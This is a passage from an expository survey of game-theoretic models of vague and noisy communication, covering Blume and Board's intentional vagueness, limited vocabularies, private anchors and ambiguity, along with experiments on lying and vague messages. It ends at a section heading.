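Noise can also help a listener without reducing anyone's conflict of interest. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, Si and Zhou (2026) study a principal, such as a university, that uses a test score to decide whether to admit an applicant. Applicants can raise their expected scores through effort, which is less burdensome for good applicants. The score equals effort plus a random error. Without the test, the principal would reject everyone.

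Making an imprecise test more accurate helps the principal. But once the test is very accurate, further improvement makes the principal worse off. Good applicants who prepare are already almost certain to pass and applicants who don't prepare are almost certain to fail, so few random mistakes remain to correct. Greater accuracy still makes preparation more likely to succeed, which persuades a few more bad applicants to prepare and get in.

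Si and Zhou say that the mechanism in Blume and colleagues' model is absent from theirs. Every applicant wants admission, whether good or bad, so errors can't bring the two sides' wishes closer together. The messages aren't cheap talk, since a high score takes effort. Noise helps the university by making effort less worthwhile for the applicants it wants to reject. In the cheap talk model, noise helps the listener by making low messages more attractive to the speakers who should send them.

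Commitment removes the need for noise in both models. If Si and Zhou's principal can commit to a pass mark in advance, greater precision always helps, because the principal can set the mark high enough that only good applicants respond to the added precision. Without that commitment, the principal would want to lower a very high pass mark after seeing the scores. Likewise, a listener who had promised to let the speaker choose any action up to 0.7 would want to overrule her once her choice revealed the state.

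## When do speakers choose to be vaguer than they need to be?

In Blume and colleagues' model of noisy talk, the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the speaker says. In *Intentional Vagueness*, the listener is more likely to confuse two messages if they are similar, so the speaker can choose how likely he is to mistake her message for another.

Blume and Board circulated this model in 2008 and published it in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* in 2014. They find that speakers often choose messages that are easier to confuse than necessary.

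### Two states and a blurred scale

The state is either 0 or 1, such as low or high ability, and p is the probability that it is 1 before anyone speaks. The speaker sends a number m between 0 and 1. The listener's interpretation q follows a bell curve around m with standard deviation σ. Losses are squared, so the listener's best action a is the probability he then gives to state 1. The speaker wants an action of b when the state is 0 and 1 + b when it is 1, where b is her bias.

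Blume and Board cite some evidence that people misunderstand ordinary phrases in this way. When Ehud Reiter and Somayajulu Sripada asked people what "knowing Java" means, some thought it was enough to have heard of the programming language, while others expected the ability to write complex programs. The model also assumes that interpretations center on what the speaker meant, which the Java example doesn't show.

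The speaker is "high" when the state is 1 and "low" when it is 0. The high speaker wants an action above 1, which the listener never takes, so she sends 1, the message that leads to the highest actions. The listener would like the low speaker to send 0, because he is least likely to confuse that with 1. Blume and Board call the low speaker intentionally vague if she sends anything above 0, and measure her vagueness by how far her message is from 0.

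The random error is equally large for every message, so 0.26 is vaguer than 0 only because its interpretations overlap more with those of 1. A listener who receives an interpretation in the overlap may be close to 50-50 about the state, which Blume and Board compare to judging a borderline case.

### A case with an exact solution

Most versions of the model have to be solved by computer, but the version with a bias of exactly 1/2 can be solved by hand. Suppose the listener expects the low speaker to send m and the high speaker to send 1.

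1. By Bayes' rule, the listener's odds on the high state after interpretation q are

a / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p) × exp((1 − m)(2q − 1 − m) / (2σ²))

The first factor on the right is the odds before he heard anything. The second is how much better q fits the message 1 than the message m.

2. The low speaker wants the action 1/2. Let q* be the interpretation that leaves the listener exactly 50-50. Setting the odds to 1 gives

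q* = (1 + m)/2 − σ² × ln(p / (1 − p)) / (1 − m)

3. The listener's action rises above 1/2 on one side of q* just as it falls below 1/2 on the other, and the errors are symmetric too. So the low speaker's best message is q* itself.

4. In equilibrium she sends what the listener expects, so q* = m. Solving for m gives

m = 1 − σ × √(2 × ln(p / (1 − p)))

If the formula gives a negative number, she sends 0. If p is 1/2 or less, only babbling is possible.

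With p = 3/4 and σ = 1/2, the odds are 3 to 1 and ln 3 is about 1.10, so m is 1 − 0.5 × 1.48, or 0.26. If the listener expected 0, she would want to send 0.23, and if he expected 0.52, she would want to send 0.19. She wants to send what he expects only when he expects 0.26. He then gives the high state a probability of 32% if he understands 0, 50% if he understands 0.26 and 90% if he understands 1.

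The low speaker is less vague when the high state is more likely. With the same σ, she sends 0.55 if p is 0.6 and 0 if p is above 0.88. A listener who already thinks the high state is likely tends to go higher than the low speaker wants, so she has more reason to distinguish herself from the high speaker.

The formula also implies that a more reliable language would not help the listener here. If σ fell from 1/2 to 1/4, the low speaker would move her message from 0.26 to 0.63, where it would be exactly as easy to confuse with 1 as before. The listener's expected loss is 0.125 for any σ above 0 and up to about 0.67, compared with 0.1875 under babbling. With no noise, however, his loss could be zero, because he would read her message as 1 only if she sent 1.

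A speaker can undo every improvement in the language only if she can adjust her message as finely as she likes, which she can't do with only a few phrases to choose from.

### When does communication need noise?

Without noise, the low speaker can either reveal the state, which leads to the action 0, or pass as high, which leads to the action 1. She wants the action b, so she reveals the state only if b is at most 1/2. If b is above 1/2, she won't reveal the state even some of the time. If she only sometimes claimed to be high, the claim would lead to an action between p and 1, which is still closer to b than 0 is, so she would prefer to make the claim every time.

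With noise, the speaker can send a message just below 1. The listener can barely distinguish it from 1, so his action stays close to p whatever he hears. If p is above the bias b, this action is slightly too high for her, so she has a reason to distinguish herself slightly. Blume and Board prove that some communication is therefore possible whenever the bias is below p. The table shows when communication is possible.

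| | Bias below p | Bias above p |
|---|---|---|
| Bias below 1/2 | With or without noise | Without noise, and sometimes with it |
| Bias above 1/2 | Only with noise | Never |

The example solved above has a bias of exactly 1/2, so honest communication without noise is still just possible. The speaker in it chooses to be vague, but the noise makes both parties worse off. For noise to help, the bias has to be above 1/2 and the high state has to be even more likely than it is in this example.

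Suppose the bias is 0.6, with p = 3/4 and σ = 1/2 as before. This case has no simple formula, but solving Blume and Board's equilibrium condition numerically gives a low message of about 0.52. That message leads to an average action of 0.63, close to the 0.6 that the low speaker wants, whereas sending 1 would lead to an average action of 0.79. The listener's expected loss is 0.158. If the language were precise, the speaker would babble and the listener's expected loss would be 0.1875.

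Noise can also destroy communication. If p is 0.1 and the bias is 0.3, honest talk works perfectly well in a precise language, but Blume and Board find that only babbling is left when σ = 1.

### A vague language and a vague speaker

With a bias of 0.6, the vague language lowers each party's expected loss by 0.029. But a low speaker loses 0.037 in this equilibrium and would lose only 0.023 under babbling, so she would prefer that the listener ignore her. The high speaker's gain more than offsets her extra loss.

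The speaker also adds vagueness of her own, and the listener would be better off without it. If she sent 0 instead of 0.52 in the low state, and he kept responding as he does in equilibrium, his loss would fall from 0.158 to 0.104. She won't send 0, because her own loss in that state would rise from 0.037 to 0.069.

On average, the speaker's added vagueness hurts her as well as the listener. If she could commit in advance to sending 0 in the low state, and the listener knew it, his expected loss would fall to 0.092 and hers would fall by the same amount. But once she learned that the state was low, she would want to break the promise. In this model, the benefit comes from the unreliable language, and the speaker's own choices reduce it.

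Something similar happens without noise. In the Crawford-Sobel example with a bias of 0.12, the listener responds to the lower message with 0.13 and the higher one with 0.63. When the state is between 0.26 and 0.38, the speaker sends the higher message even though 0.13 is closer to the state. Blume and Board also count this as intentional vagueness, since the listener would have preferred the lower one.

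In both models, the speaker chooses a message but cannot control how noisy the language is. Blume and Board contrast this with a model by Torun Dewan and David Myatt, in which party leaders choose how clearly they speak and may obfuscate to stop activists' attention from turning to other leaders. Blume and Board's later work makes each party's command of the language uncertain, which leads to disagreements about what messages mean, as Chiba (2019) explains in *Vagueness of Language*.

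### Excess demand for vagueness

To find equilibria in general, Blume and Board ask how much the low speaker would gain by sending a message slightly higher than the listener expects. They call this her excess demand for vagueness, by analogy with the excess demand for a good in a market. After some rearrangement, it is

z = 2(1 − m)/σ² × average of (b − a) × a(1 − a)

The average covers all the interpretations that message m can produce. A slightly higher message raises the listener's action a, which helps the low speaker when a is below b and hurts her when a is above b. The factor a(1 − a) gives more weight to interpretations that leave the listener undecided, because a small change in what he hears then affects his action most.

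The speaker wants to send a higher message than the listener expects if z is positive at the expected message, and a lower one if z is negative. In equilibrium, therefore, either z is zero, or z is negative and the low message is 0, the lowest she can send. At m = 1, z is always zero and both speakers send the same message, so they are babbling.

Near m = 1, the listener's action is close to p whatever he hears, so z has the same sign as b − p. The low speaker therefore starts moving away from 1 only if the bias b is below p.

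A more biased speaker is not always vaguer, as Blume and Board's counterexamples show. With p = 0.1, σ = 1 and a bias of 0.13, there are two informative equilibria, one with a low message of 0 and the other with a low message of 0.27. In the second, z rises as m rises, and a slightly larger bias would move the low message closer to 0.

They exclude such cases by imagining that the low speaker gradually raises her message while z is positive and lowers it while z is negative, with the listener always keeping up with the change. If she starts slightly above 0.27 in the last example, z is positive, so her message rises until she is babbling. If she starts slightly below, it falls to 0. An equilibrium between 0 and 1 is stable if z changes from positive to negative there as her message rises, because she then returns to it after any small departure.

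At a stable equilibrium of this kind, vagueness must rise with bias. A larger bias raises z at every message below 1, since b appears only in the term b − a. So z becomes positive at the old equilibrium, and she has to move up to bring it back to zero. In symbols, the rate at which the low message rises with bias is

dm/db = −(∂z/∂b) / (∂z/∂m)

The numerator ∂z/∂b is positive and the denominator is negative at a stable equilibrium, so the whole expression is positive. The table shows an example with p = 3/4 and σ = 1/2.

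| Bias | Low speaker's message | Listener's loss with noise | Listener's lowest loss without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.158 | 0.1875 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.179 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 or more | Babbling | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The low speaker is not intentionally vague until the bias reaches about 0.43. After that, she becomes vaguer quite quickly. Blume and Board note that Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee (2008) similarly expect people to use more hints and innuendo when their interests conflict more.

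The same process gives some reason to expect that people would not stay at babbling when the bias is below p. Babbling at m = 1 is then unstable, and a low speaker who departs slightly from it will keep moving away. This range includes every case where communication is possible only with noise. When the bias is above p, babbling is stable.

Blume and Board's second argument against babbling doesn't depend on gradual adjustment. A babbling speaker does equally well with any message, so she could drift into using messages informatively. Once the listener responded, each party would have a single best strategy, and neither would want to return to babbling.

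### More than two states

Blume and Board then allow any finite number of states between 0 and 1, and look at equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower message. Two states can share a message only if that message is 0 or 1. In each remaining state, the speaker sends a message unique to that state, and it is always higher than the listener would like, given how he responds.

That last point follows because, in any state, the listener wants a lower action than the speaker does. The listener therefore has the same preferences as a speaker in a lower state, who would want to send a lower message.

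In one example with nine evenly spaced and equally likely states, a bias of 0.03 and σ = 0.3, the speaker sends 0 in the lowest three states and 1 in the highest four. Each of the two states in between has its own message, so the speaker uses only four messages for nine states.

The link between bias and vagueness is also weaker with many states. A larger bias would make the speaker want to raise her message in every state if the listener's responses stayed fixed, but his responses change as she adjusts, which can reverse her incentive in some states. The messages he would prefer also shift, so even if she raised all of hers, she might not be vaguer in every state by Blume and Board's measure.

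Noise can let the speaker send a different message in every state when she otherwise could not. Suppose there are four states, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the bias is 0.2. That bias is too large for full honesty in a precise language, because a speaker in state 0 would pretend the state was 1/3. Blume and Board find an equilibrium with four different messages when σ = 0.2 and each state is ten times as likely as the one below it.

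This is a modest result. Different messages can still lead to the same interpretation, so the listener does not learn the state exactly. He also has little to learn, because the highest state has a probability of 90% before anyone speaks. If he ignored the speaker, his expected loss would be only about 0.014.

When the speaker and listener want the same thing, strong noise can have the opposite effect. Blume and Board consider four states and no bias. Without noise, any four different messages can identify the states. With σ = 0.1, the speaker can still send a different message in each state. With σ = 1, a speaker in either middle state prefers to send the same message as in the nearest end state, so only the messages 0 and 1 are used. Similarly, people on a bad phone line might use only a few words that are hard to confuse.

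Blume and Board mention simulations by Gerhard Jäger in which vowel systems shaped by this kind of noise closely resemble those of real languages. Noise can therefore leave people with a coarse set of sounds or words even when nobody wants to hide anything, so a lack of fine distinctions is not in itself a sign of intentional vagueness.

### Is the low speaker vague, or is she exaggerating?

A speaker who sends 0.26 or 0.52 when she could send 0 seems to be exaggerating as much as being vague. Blume and Board measure vagueness by what the listener would have preferred to hear. By that measure, a low speaker who claimed to be high would be as vague as possible, though most people would call her claim a lie. In cheap talk, the numbers have no meaning apart from how speakers use them, so we can't distinguish exaggeration from vagueness within the model.

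In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) assume that words have a meaning independent of how the speaker uses them. Their speaker has private information about the state and wants the listener to believe it is as high as possible, but the available words don't quite fit what she knows. For example, a job applicant may know how much her grades overstate her ability. She lies if her report differs from what the language prescribes, such as her actual grades. She deceives the listener if he ends up with a different belief from her own. A listener who knows how much she exaggerates can correct for it, so she can lie without deceiving him. She may also deceive him by truthfully reporting grades that overstate her ability.

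The speaker faces one penalty for lying and another for deceiving, and each rises with the square of the gap. The example below follows from the paper's equilibrium formulas. In it, the speaker knows the state exactly, and both the state and the misfit between language and state have a variance of 1. The weight on deception is fixed at 1.

| Weight on lying | Average exaggeration | Share of the misfit she passes on | Listener's expected loss |
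|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 62% | 0.276 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 10% | 0.010 |

A heavy penalty for lying makes the speaker stick to the prescribed words, including any error in them. She hardly exaggerates, but the listener learns less. A penalty for deception makes her correct for the error instead. With a weight of 1 on lying and none on deception, she would pass on the whole error, and the listener would lose 0.5 instead of 0.276.

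In the last row, as the weight on lying approaches zero, the listener learns almost everything, but the speaker's exaggeration and the penalties she incurs grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect she would refuse to speak if she could. To get nearly full disclosure with less burden on the speaker, they recommend strong penalties for deception and some tolerance for lying.

Their result also requires a scale with no top, so that a speaker with better news can always report a higher number. In Blume and Board's model the scale stops at 1, so the high speaker can't move further up when the low speaker comes closer.

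## Where can useful imprecision come from if the speaker cannot be trusted to supply it?

In both models of noisy language, the noise is part of the language and the speaker cannot remove it. Kellner and Le Quement point out in *Modes of ambiguous communication* that the speaker in Blume and colleagues' model would strictly prefer a clear message if she had one. De Jaegher and van Rooij raise the same problem with a noisy version of their Romeo and Juliet game.

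In this version, Juliet always tells the truth, but Romeo doesn't always hear what she says. "I love you" gets through 45% of the time and is otherwise lost. "I like you" gets through 52% of the time, is lost 28% of the time, and is heard as "I love you" the remaining 20%. Romeo believes whatever he hears, and if he hears nothing he allows for both love and fondness. This is an equilibrium, and unlike the mixed equilibrium, it doesn't require anybody to be indifferent. A merely fond Juliet expects −0.08 if she tells the truth and −0.10 if she lies. When Romeo hears "I love you", he expects 2.08 from acting on it and 2 from allowing for both.

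If Juliet could secretly make sure that Romeo hears her, she would say a clear "I love you" whatever she felt, and they would be babbling again. Announcing that her messages are unreliable wouldn't help, because she could say that even if it were false. Romeo has to be able to see for himself that she can't control how he will understand her.

De Jaegher and van Rooij doubt that ordinary language contains noise of this kind. Blume and colleagues had suggested that Romeo takes "I love you" to mean that Juliet is probably in love, while knowing that people occasionally say it out of mere fondness. But then Romeo's uncertainty comes from Juliet's choice of words, as in the mixed equilibrium, and she could choose differently. A convincing source of useful noise has to leave the listener uncertain for a reason that the speaker can't remove or wouldn't want to.

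### Accepting the risk of being missed

De Jaegher suggested in 2003 that unreliability can itself be a signal. In De Jaegher and van Rooij's example, the message "I like you" is lost a third of the time and "I love you" two-thirds of the time, as if Juliet said the first outright and only hinted at the second. Romeo never mistakes one message for the other, so he believes whichever reaches him. If he hears nothing, the probability that she loves him is 2/3, and he is only just willing to allow for both possibilities.

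The arrangement works because a Juliet in love gains more than a merely fond one when Romeo acts as though she loves him. Compared with Romeo hearing nothing, the Juliet in love then gains 3 and the fond one 2, while either gains 1 if he treats her as a friend. The hint reaches Romeo half as often as the plain statement, so a fond Juliet does equally well with either, while a Juliet in love prefers the hint. On average Romeo gets 2.5 and Juliet 0.33, compared with 2 and −0.5 under babbling.

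The objection about control still applies. If a fond Juliet could drop the hint twice and Romeo didn't allow for it, he would catch it five times in nine, and her payoff would rise from −1/3 to 1/9. The hint is therefore credible only if she can't repeat it or make it plainer. It also isn't vague, since Romeo knows exactly what each message means when he catches it and is left in doubt only by silence.

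### Moods that the other party cannot see

De Jaegher and van Rooij think a more plausible source is context that the parties only partly share. In their example, Romeo and Juliet go on a date before she speaks, and each has either an excellent time or a nice one. Juliet says "I love you" if she loves him, but also if she is only fond of him and has just had an excellent time. Romeo can't see how much she enjoyed the evening. If he had a nice time, he acts on her words, but if he had an excellent time, he allows for the possibility that she is only fond of him.

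If excellent and nice evenings are equally likely and the two moods are unrelated, this reproduces the mixed equilibrium exactly, with the moods replacing the coins that Romeo and Juliet would otherwise toss.

People on the same date probably enjoy it to a similar degree, which gives Romeo a reason to follow his rule but Juliet a reason to depart from the plan. If he had only a nice time, she probably did too, so she is unlikely to be saying "I love you" just because of an excellent evening. Suppose their moods match 60% of the time. A fond Juliet who had an excellent time then expects Romeo to act on "I love you" only 40% of the time. Saying it is worth −0.2 to her, so she would rather say "I like you", which is worth 0. After a merely nice evening, "I love you" would be worth 0.2 to her, so she would do the opposite of what the plan requires. If their moods tended to differ instead, Juliet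 would follow the plan and Romeo would not.

So when each person has two moods, the equilibrium survives only if one person's mood reveals nothing about the other's. De Jaegher and van Rooij argue that equilibria with related moods must also exist, because such private events can reproduce anything a mediator could achieve by garbling Juliet's messages. But these equilibria would need more than two moods, and they don't construct one.

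The date story answers the objection about control better than the hint does, because Juliet can speak as clearly as she likes. The story only requires that she can't read Romeo's mood. If she could, a fond Juliet would say "I love you" even when he had merely had a nice time, and he could no longer safely believe it. Her inability to read his mood is easy to accept, since people often can't tell how their words will strike someone. It is harder to see why a fond Juliet would let her own mood decide what she says, because she gains nothing by it when their moods are unrelated.

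Juliet follows an exact rule in choosing her words here, but the rule depends on something Romeo can't observe. De Jaegher and van Rooij therefore attribute the vagueness to the context in which she uses them. Romeo's uncertainty is at least close to that of a listener who doesn't know which comparison group a speaker has in mind when she says "tall".

### Which words does the speaker know?

Imprecision can come from a limited vocabulary. In *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009), only the speaker knows which words she knows. For example, a tourist might see a doctor abroad about a pain whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can always stay silent, and there is a 50% chance that she also knows the local word for "severe". Both want the doctor to judge the pain correctly, and each loses the square of his error.

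If she knows the word, she uses it for any pain above 0.618. A doctor who hears it chooses 0.809, the middle of that range. A doctor who hears nothing can't tell whether the pain is mild or the patient lacks the word:

- If he knew that she had the word, he would choose 0.309.
- If he knew that she lacked it, he would choose 0.5.
- Since he knows neither, he chooses 0.427, the average weighted by how likely each explanation is.

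His uncertainty about the tourist's vocabulary makes both of them worse off. Their expected loss is 0.061, but it would be 0.052 if he could tell which tourists knew the word. The published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), concentrates on people who, like these two, have shared interests, and it calls such indeterminate meaning "optimal". Here "optimal" means that the indeterminacy is part of the best use of an imperfectly shared language, although a fully shared language would be better.

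When interests conflict, uncertainty about the speaker's vocabulary can have the same effect as lost letters. Suppose that the bias is 0.3 and every message arrives, but 13.5% of speakers lack a particular word. Speakers who know the word use it in states above 0.133 and otherwise stay silent. Those who lack it are always silent. The listener then responds to silence by choosing 0.30, as he did when a letter might have gone missing, and both parties gain as much as they did from the best noise. Blume and Board prove that a suitable gap in vocabulary achieves the lowest possible loss whatever the speaker's bias.

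Blume and Board show that a single vocabulary can work for every level of bias between the parties if some words are known to everybody, some to hardly anybody, and the rest fall at every point in between. The parties can then pick a word whose rarity suits their level of bias.

A speaker who lacks the word would often like to say "I don't know the word for this". But if the listener believed her and chose 0.5, speakers who did know the word would say the same thing in states between 0.1 and about 0.23, so he can reasonably treat the statement as silence. Limited vocabulary therefore answers the objection about control better than a lost pigeon does, because the speaker can neither use the missing word nor prove that she lacks it. It explains vagueness among fluent adults less well, since they mostly know the same everyday words. *Cheap Talk with Coarse Understanding* relaxes the assumption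 by letting the speaker use words she doesn't fully understand. For those words, her expectations about the listener's response are correct only on average.

People may also be unsure what the other person knows about their vocabulary. *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) describes a customer who wants a bow saw, doesn't know what it is called, and asks for a hacksaw. The clerk may not know whether she really wants a hacksaw. Even a customer who knows the right term may wonder whether the clerk knows that she knows it, and these doubts can continue through any number of further steps. The doubts do almost no harm on average if the two want the same thing, but if their interests differ, the doubts can prevent communication entirely, however many steps of knowledge they share.

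Lipman describes the speaker in *Language Barriers* as precise in one sense and vague in another. Silence means exactly that the state is low or the speaker lacks the word. But the listener cares only about the state, and silence leaves every state possible. When only one word can be missing, the chance of silence still drops abruptly at the cutoff between low and high states. If speakers could lack any combination of words, including the option of silence, every message would leave every state possible, since some speakers would have no other message to send.

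### When "large" means different amounts

Chiba extends this approach to speakers who all know the same words but apply them on different scales. Suppose an engineer tells a manager whether a machine needs a large repair or none, and both are equally likely. A large repair costs 1 on half of the machines and 1.6 on the other half, and only the engineer knows which kind this machine is. She wants a budget 0.6 above the true cost, while the manager wants the budget to match the cost.

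If the manager knew that the machine was of the cheaper kind, he would respond to "large" with a budget of 1. An engineer whose machine needed no repair would want 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so she would lie, and the manager would learn nothing from her. If he doesn't know the kind, he responds to "large" with 1.3. Since 0.6 is closer to 0 than to 1.3, she tells the truth. Not knowing the kind of machine reduces his expected loss from 0.125 to 0.045.

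The manager benefits from not knowing which kind of machine it is only when the engineer's bias is between 0.5 and 0.65. Below 0.5, she would be honest about either kind, so he would do better to know which it was. Above 0.65, even the prospect of 1.3 is not enough to keep her honest, and his ignorance again makes him worse off.

The engineer can't clear up the uncertainty by naming the kind of machine, because she would sometimes gain by lying. If her bias is 0.6 and the cheaper kind needs a large repair, she wants a budget of 1.6, which is exactly what she would get by claiming that the machine was the other kind. Of the sources of imprecision so far, this seems closest to everyday vagueness, because each engineer has a definite amount in mind when she says "large" but the manager doesn't know which amount.

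### Reports tied to a private standard

A financial analyst who publishes a price target often has a valuation model that outsiders can't see. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, calls the figure from such a model an anchor, meaning what the speaker would report if she were not trying to influence anyone. Departing from the anchor has drawbacks for her, such as legal exposure or a bad conscience, so her report is no longer cheap talk.

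In one version, the state and the anchor's error both follow bell curves with a variance of 1. The speaker's bias is 0.5, and she incurs a penalty equal to a weight times the squared distance between her report and her anchor. According to Bertomeu's formulas, the listener's expected loss is 0.45 with a weight of 5, 0.15 with a weight of 0.5, and 0.002 with a weight of 0.05. The speaker therefore tells him more when the penalty for departing from her anchor is smaller.

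When the penalty is heavy, the speaker reports the anchor, including its error. When it is light, she chooses her report mainly for the action it will produce, and the action she wants depends on the state, not the anchor. A change in the state moves her report about 1.1 times as much as an equal change in the anchor's error when the penalty has a weight of 5, and 20 times as much when the weight is 0.05. She also inflates her reports, by an average of 9.5 under the lightest of these penalties, but the listener knows her bias and subtracts the inflation.

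With no penalty, nothing would limit the inflation, and the two would be back to cheap talk. Even a tiny penalty stops it at the point where the penalty for adding more would exceed her gain.

This leaves the speaker much worse off. With a weight of 0.05, her penalties and losses total 4.8, compared with 1.25 if she babbled and incurred no penalty. The general result is less secure than this example. Bertomeu proves that small penalties lead to near-full revelation for a wider class of payoffs, but the proof assumes that the listener's responses approach those he would choose with full information, which is a large part of what needs proving.

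An anchor can support communication even if it is unrelated to the state, because speakers in different states have different reasons to depart from it. But in the version with normal distributions, this works only if the weight times the anchor's variance exactly equals the state's variance. A biased speaker would also prefer to send messages that carry no information about the state.

When the bias is low, both parties do better with plain cheap talk. The anchor's error reduces the listener's payoff by the same amount at every bias, but the intervals of cheap talk become finer as the bias shrinks, so the loss from them approaches zero.

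A speaker can also combine labels with numbers, as analysts do when they publish a price target along with a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. In Bertomeu's model, the speaker chooses a cheap talk label before she sees her anchor and then reports a number. The listener learns more from the number about the state within the label's range. But the number also makes the higher of two neighboring labels more attractive to a speaker near the boundary, so the labels have to cover wider ranges to keep her honest. If the bias is low, the ranges are already narrow, so the number adds little information and the loss from widening them is greater than the gain. With a moderate bias the ranges are wide, and the combination can be better for both parties than labels or numbers alone.

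Reports of this kind look vague from outside, because speakers in the same state give different numbers and, in the bell-curve version, no number rules out any state. But they are informative because the speaker faces a penalty for departing from her standard, and no vagueness is required. When the anchor is related to the state, the listener's loss always rises with the size of the anchor's error.

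### Advice when nobody knows the odds

Kellner and Le Quement model a speaker who could send a clear message but may still prefer an unclear one. In a courtroom version, an expert advises a judge. Both know only a range for the probability that the defendant is guilty, and they judge each option by its worst expected result within that range.

Suppose the evidence leaves the expert with a range of 45% to 65% for the probability of guilt, and she assigns a loss of 0.5 to either convicting an innocent defendant or acquitting a guilty one. In the worst case, conviction has an expected loss of 0.275 and acquittal 0.325. Tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the probability of guilt, so she strictly prefers the coin, whereas Juliet was indifferent when she mixed.

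If the expert tossed the coin herself and the result required her to recommend acquittal, she would again face a worst case of 0.325 and would want to ignore the toss. A statement that the judge might take either way solves this problem, because his interpretation, which she does not control, settles the matter after she has spoken. Kellner and Le Quement compare such messages to "an outside garbling device".

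If the judge weighs the two errors as the adviser does, she may be able to say that the evidence is inconclusive and let him hedge, which he could do by choosing an intermediate sentence instead of tossing a coin. If he is readier to convict than she is, he would hedge in different proportions, and she can get the outcome she wants only by randomizing her own advice. Even a judge who agrees with her can undermine this plan if she has only two messages and the range is wide, because when he hears "convict", he considers his own worst case and may hedge again.

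Slight uncertainty about the odds can also make communication informative where there would otherwise be only babbling. Suppose a judge who knew the odds would convict even after the expert reported that the evidence of guilt was not strong. If he is slightly uncertain about the odds, he hedges after that report and sometimes acquits, so her advice affects the verdict. Kellner and Le Quement prove that this can benefit the expert whatever the true odds within the range, but the judge may be worse off.

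The statement that suits the expert has two separate readings and needs no borderline cases, so it is closer to ambiguity than to vagueness. Her reason for using it also depends on her not settling on a single probability of guilt. If she did, a coin toss between the two verdicts could never be better than the better verdict.

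## Do people use vague messages in this way?

Agranov and Schotter note in *Language and government coordination* that when every message gets through, the words used in cheap talk are arbitrary, so a leader might as well say "the state is a star". Letting speakers be vague as well as precise should therefore make no difference.

Economists have tested this by letting some subjects send only precise messages while others could also send vague ones. The vague messages in these experiments are nearly always coarse, such as "the number is 1, 2 or 3".

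### Vague messages in place of lies

*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) reports an experiment in which 96 subjects played 21 rounds of a game about a shared project. The project's value was low, intermediate or high with equal probability, and only the leader knew which. She decided whether to contribute, and the follower saw her decision before making his own.

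If the value is low, contributing is a waste, and if it is high, each player should contribute regardless of what the other does. The players' interests conflict when the value is intermediate. Each earns 40 points if neither contributes and 90 if both do, but either can earn 10 more by letting the other contribute alone.

Suppose the follower has seen the leader contribute. If he contributes too, he gains 20 points when the value is high and loses 10 when it is intermediate. If he thinks the two values are equally likely, he expects to gain 5 points on average, so he contributes. The leader therefore wants to contribute at both values without letting the follower find out which it is.

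One third of the subjects could not send messages, one third could name only one value, and the rest could also name several values or send a blank message. The table shows what leaders said.

| Leader's message | Intermediate value, precise messages only | Intermediate value, vague messages allowed | High value, vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| "Intermediate" | 28% | 28% | 2% |
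| "High" | 63% | 28% | 78% |
| Several values, or blank | not available | 40% | 19% |

Leaders admitted that the value was intermediate equally often whether or not they could be vague. They lied much less when they could be vague, so vague messages replaced lies, not admissions. A leader who cared only about getting the follower to contribute had no reason to switch from lying to being vague. When the leader had contributed, followers contributed 87% of the time after the message "high", 79% after a blank message and 71% after "intermediate or high".

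To hide an intermediate value, leaders would have to be equally vague about a high one. Most weren't, because they were happy to announce good news precisely. Serra-Garcia and colleagues call this overcommunication, meaning that speakers reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

It did the leaders little harm. The pairs earned about the same share of the highest possible total in all three groups: 87.3% without messages, 85.7% with precise messages and 87.5% with vague ones. So vague messages let leaders avoid lying but did not noticeably raise the players' earnings. With only four independent sets of players in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

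Serra-Garcia and colleagues conclude that followers didn't realize what leaders were hiding with vague messages. This is true of the message "intermediate or high", but followers who trusted a blank message were not making a mistake. Leaders who contributed sent "intermediate or high" 15 times, only twice when the value was high, and followers who contributed in response lost 12 points on average. They sent the blank message 22 times, nine of them when the value was high, so followers who contributed after it gained about 2 points on average.

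Followers' response to "intermediate" is harder to explain. When leaders contributed and admitted that the value was intermediate, followers contributed 33% of the time if only precise messages were available, but 74% if leaders could also have been vague. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that followers may pay less attention to messages when there are more of them.

### Vagueness when there is nobody to persuade

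Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, studied lying in an experiment where no listener had to make a decision. Each of their 231 student subjects saw a random number from 1 to 10, was asked to report it, and earned 50 cents times the number reported. In one task they had to report a single number. In the other they could report several, and the computer picked one of these at random to set the payment. Somebody who saw a 3 could truthfully report "3, 8, 9 or 10", which averages 7.5, the highest average possible for a report that includes 3.

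In some sessions, the software recorded what each of 97 anonymous subjects had seen. Of these subjects, 43% lied when they had to give one number and 31% lied when they could be vague. Sixteen lied only when they had to give one number. When they could be vague, these sixteen reported about 1.2 points less on average, giving up nearly 60 cents each to avoid an outright lie.

Concern for how they appeared to others also affected what subjects reported. About half of the anonymous subjects gave vague reports, compared with 75% of those whose answers the experimenter could link to their names. Most of the anonymous subjects who were vague just added 10 to the number they had seen. Far fewer of the identifiable subjects used such an obvious trick.

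The noise models leave out the desire to avoid lying, because the speaker in them cares only about what the listener does. But nobody here had an action to choose, so people will be vague to avoid lying even when vagueness has no strategic purpose. A vague message from a biased speaker is therefore weak evidence for the noise models, though this finding doesn't refute them.

The experimenter did not benefit from the extra honesty. The average report in the recorded sessions rose from 7.6 to 8.1 when subjects could be vague, partly because people who told the truth in both tasks now reported about 2 points more than they had seen. These subjects seem to have minded lying more than misleading someone with a true statement. Bertomeu and Cheynel, by contrast, recommended penalizing deception more heavily than lying.

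### A biased speaker with more messages to choose from

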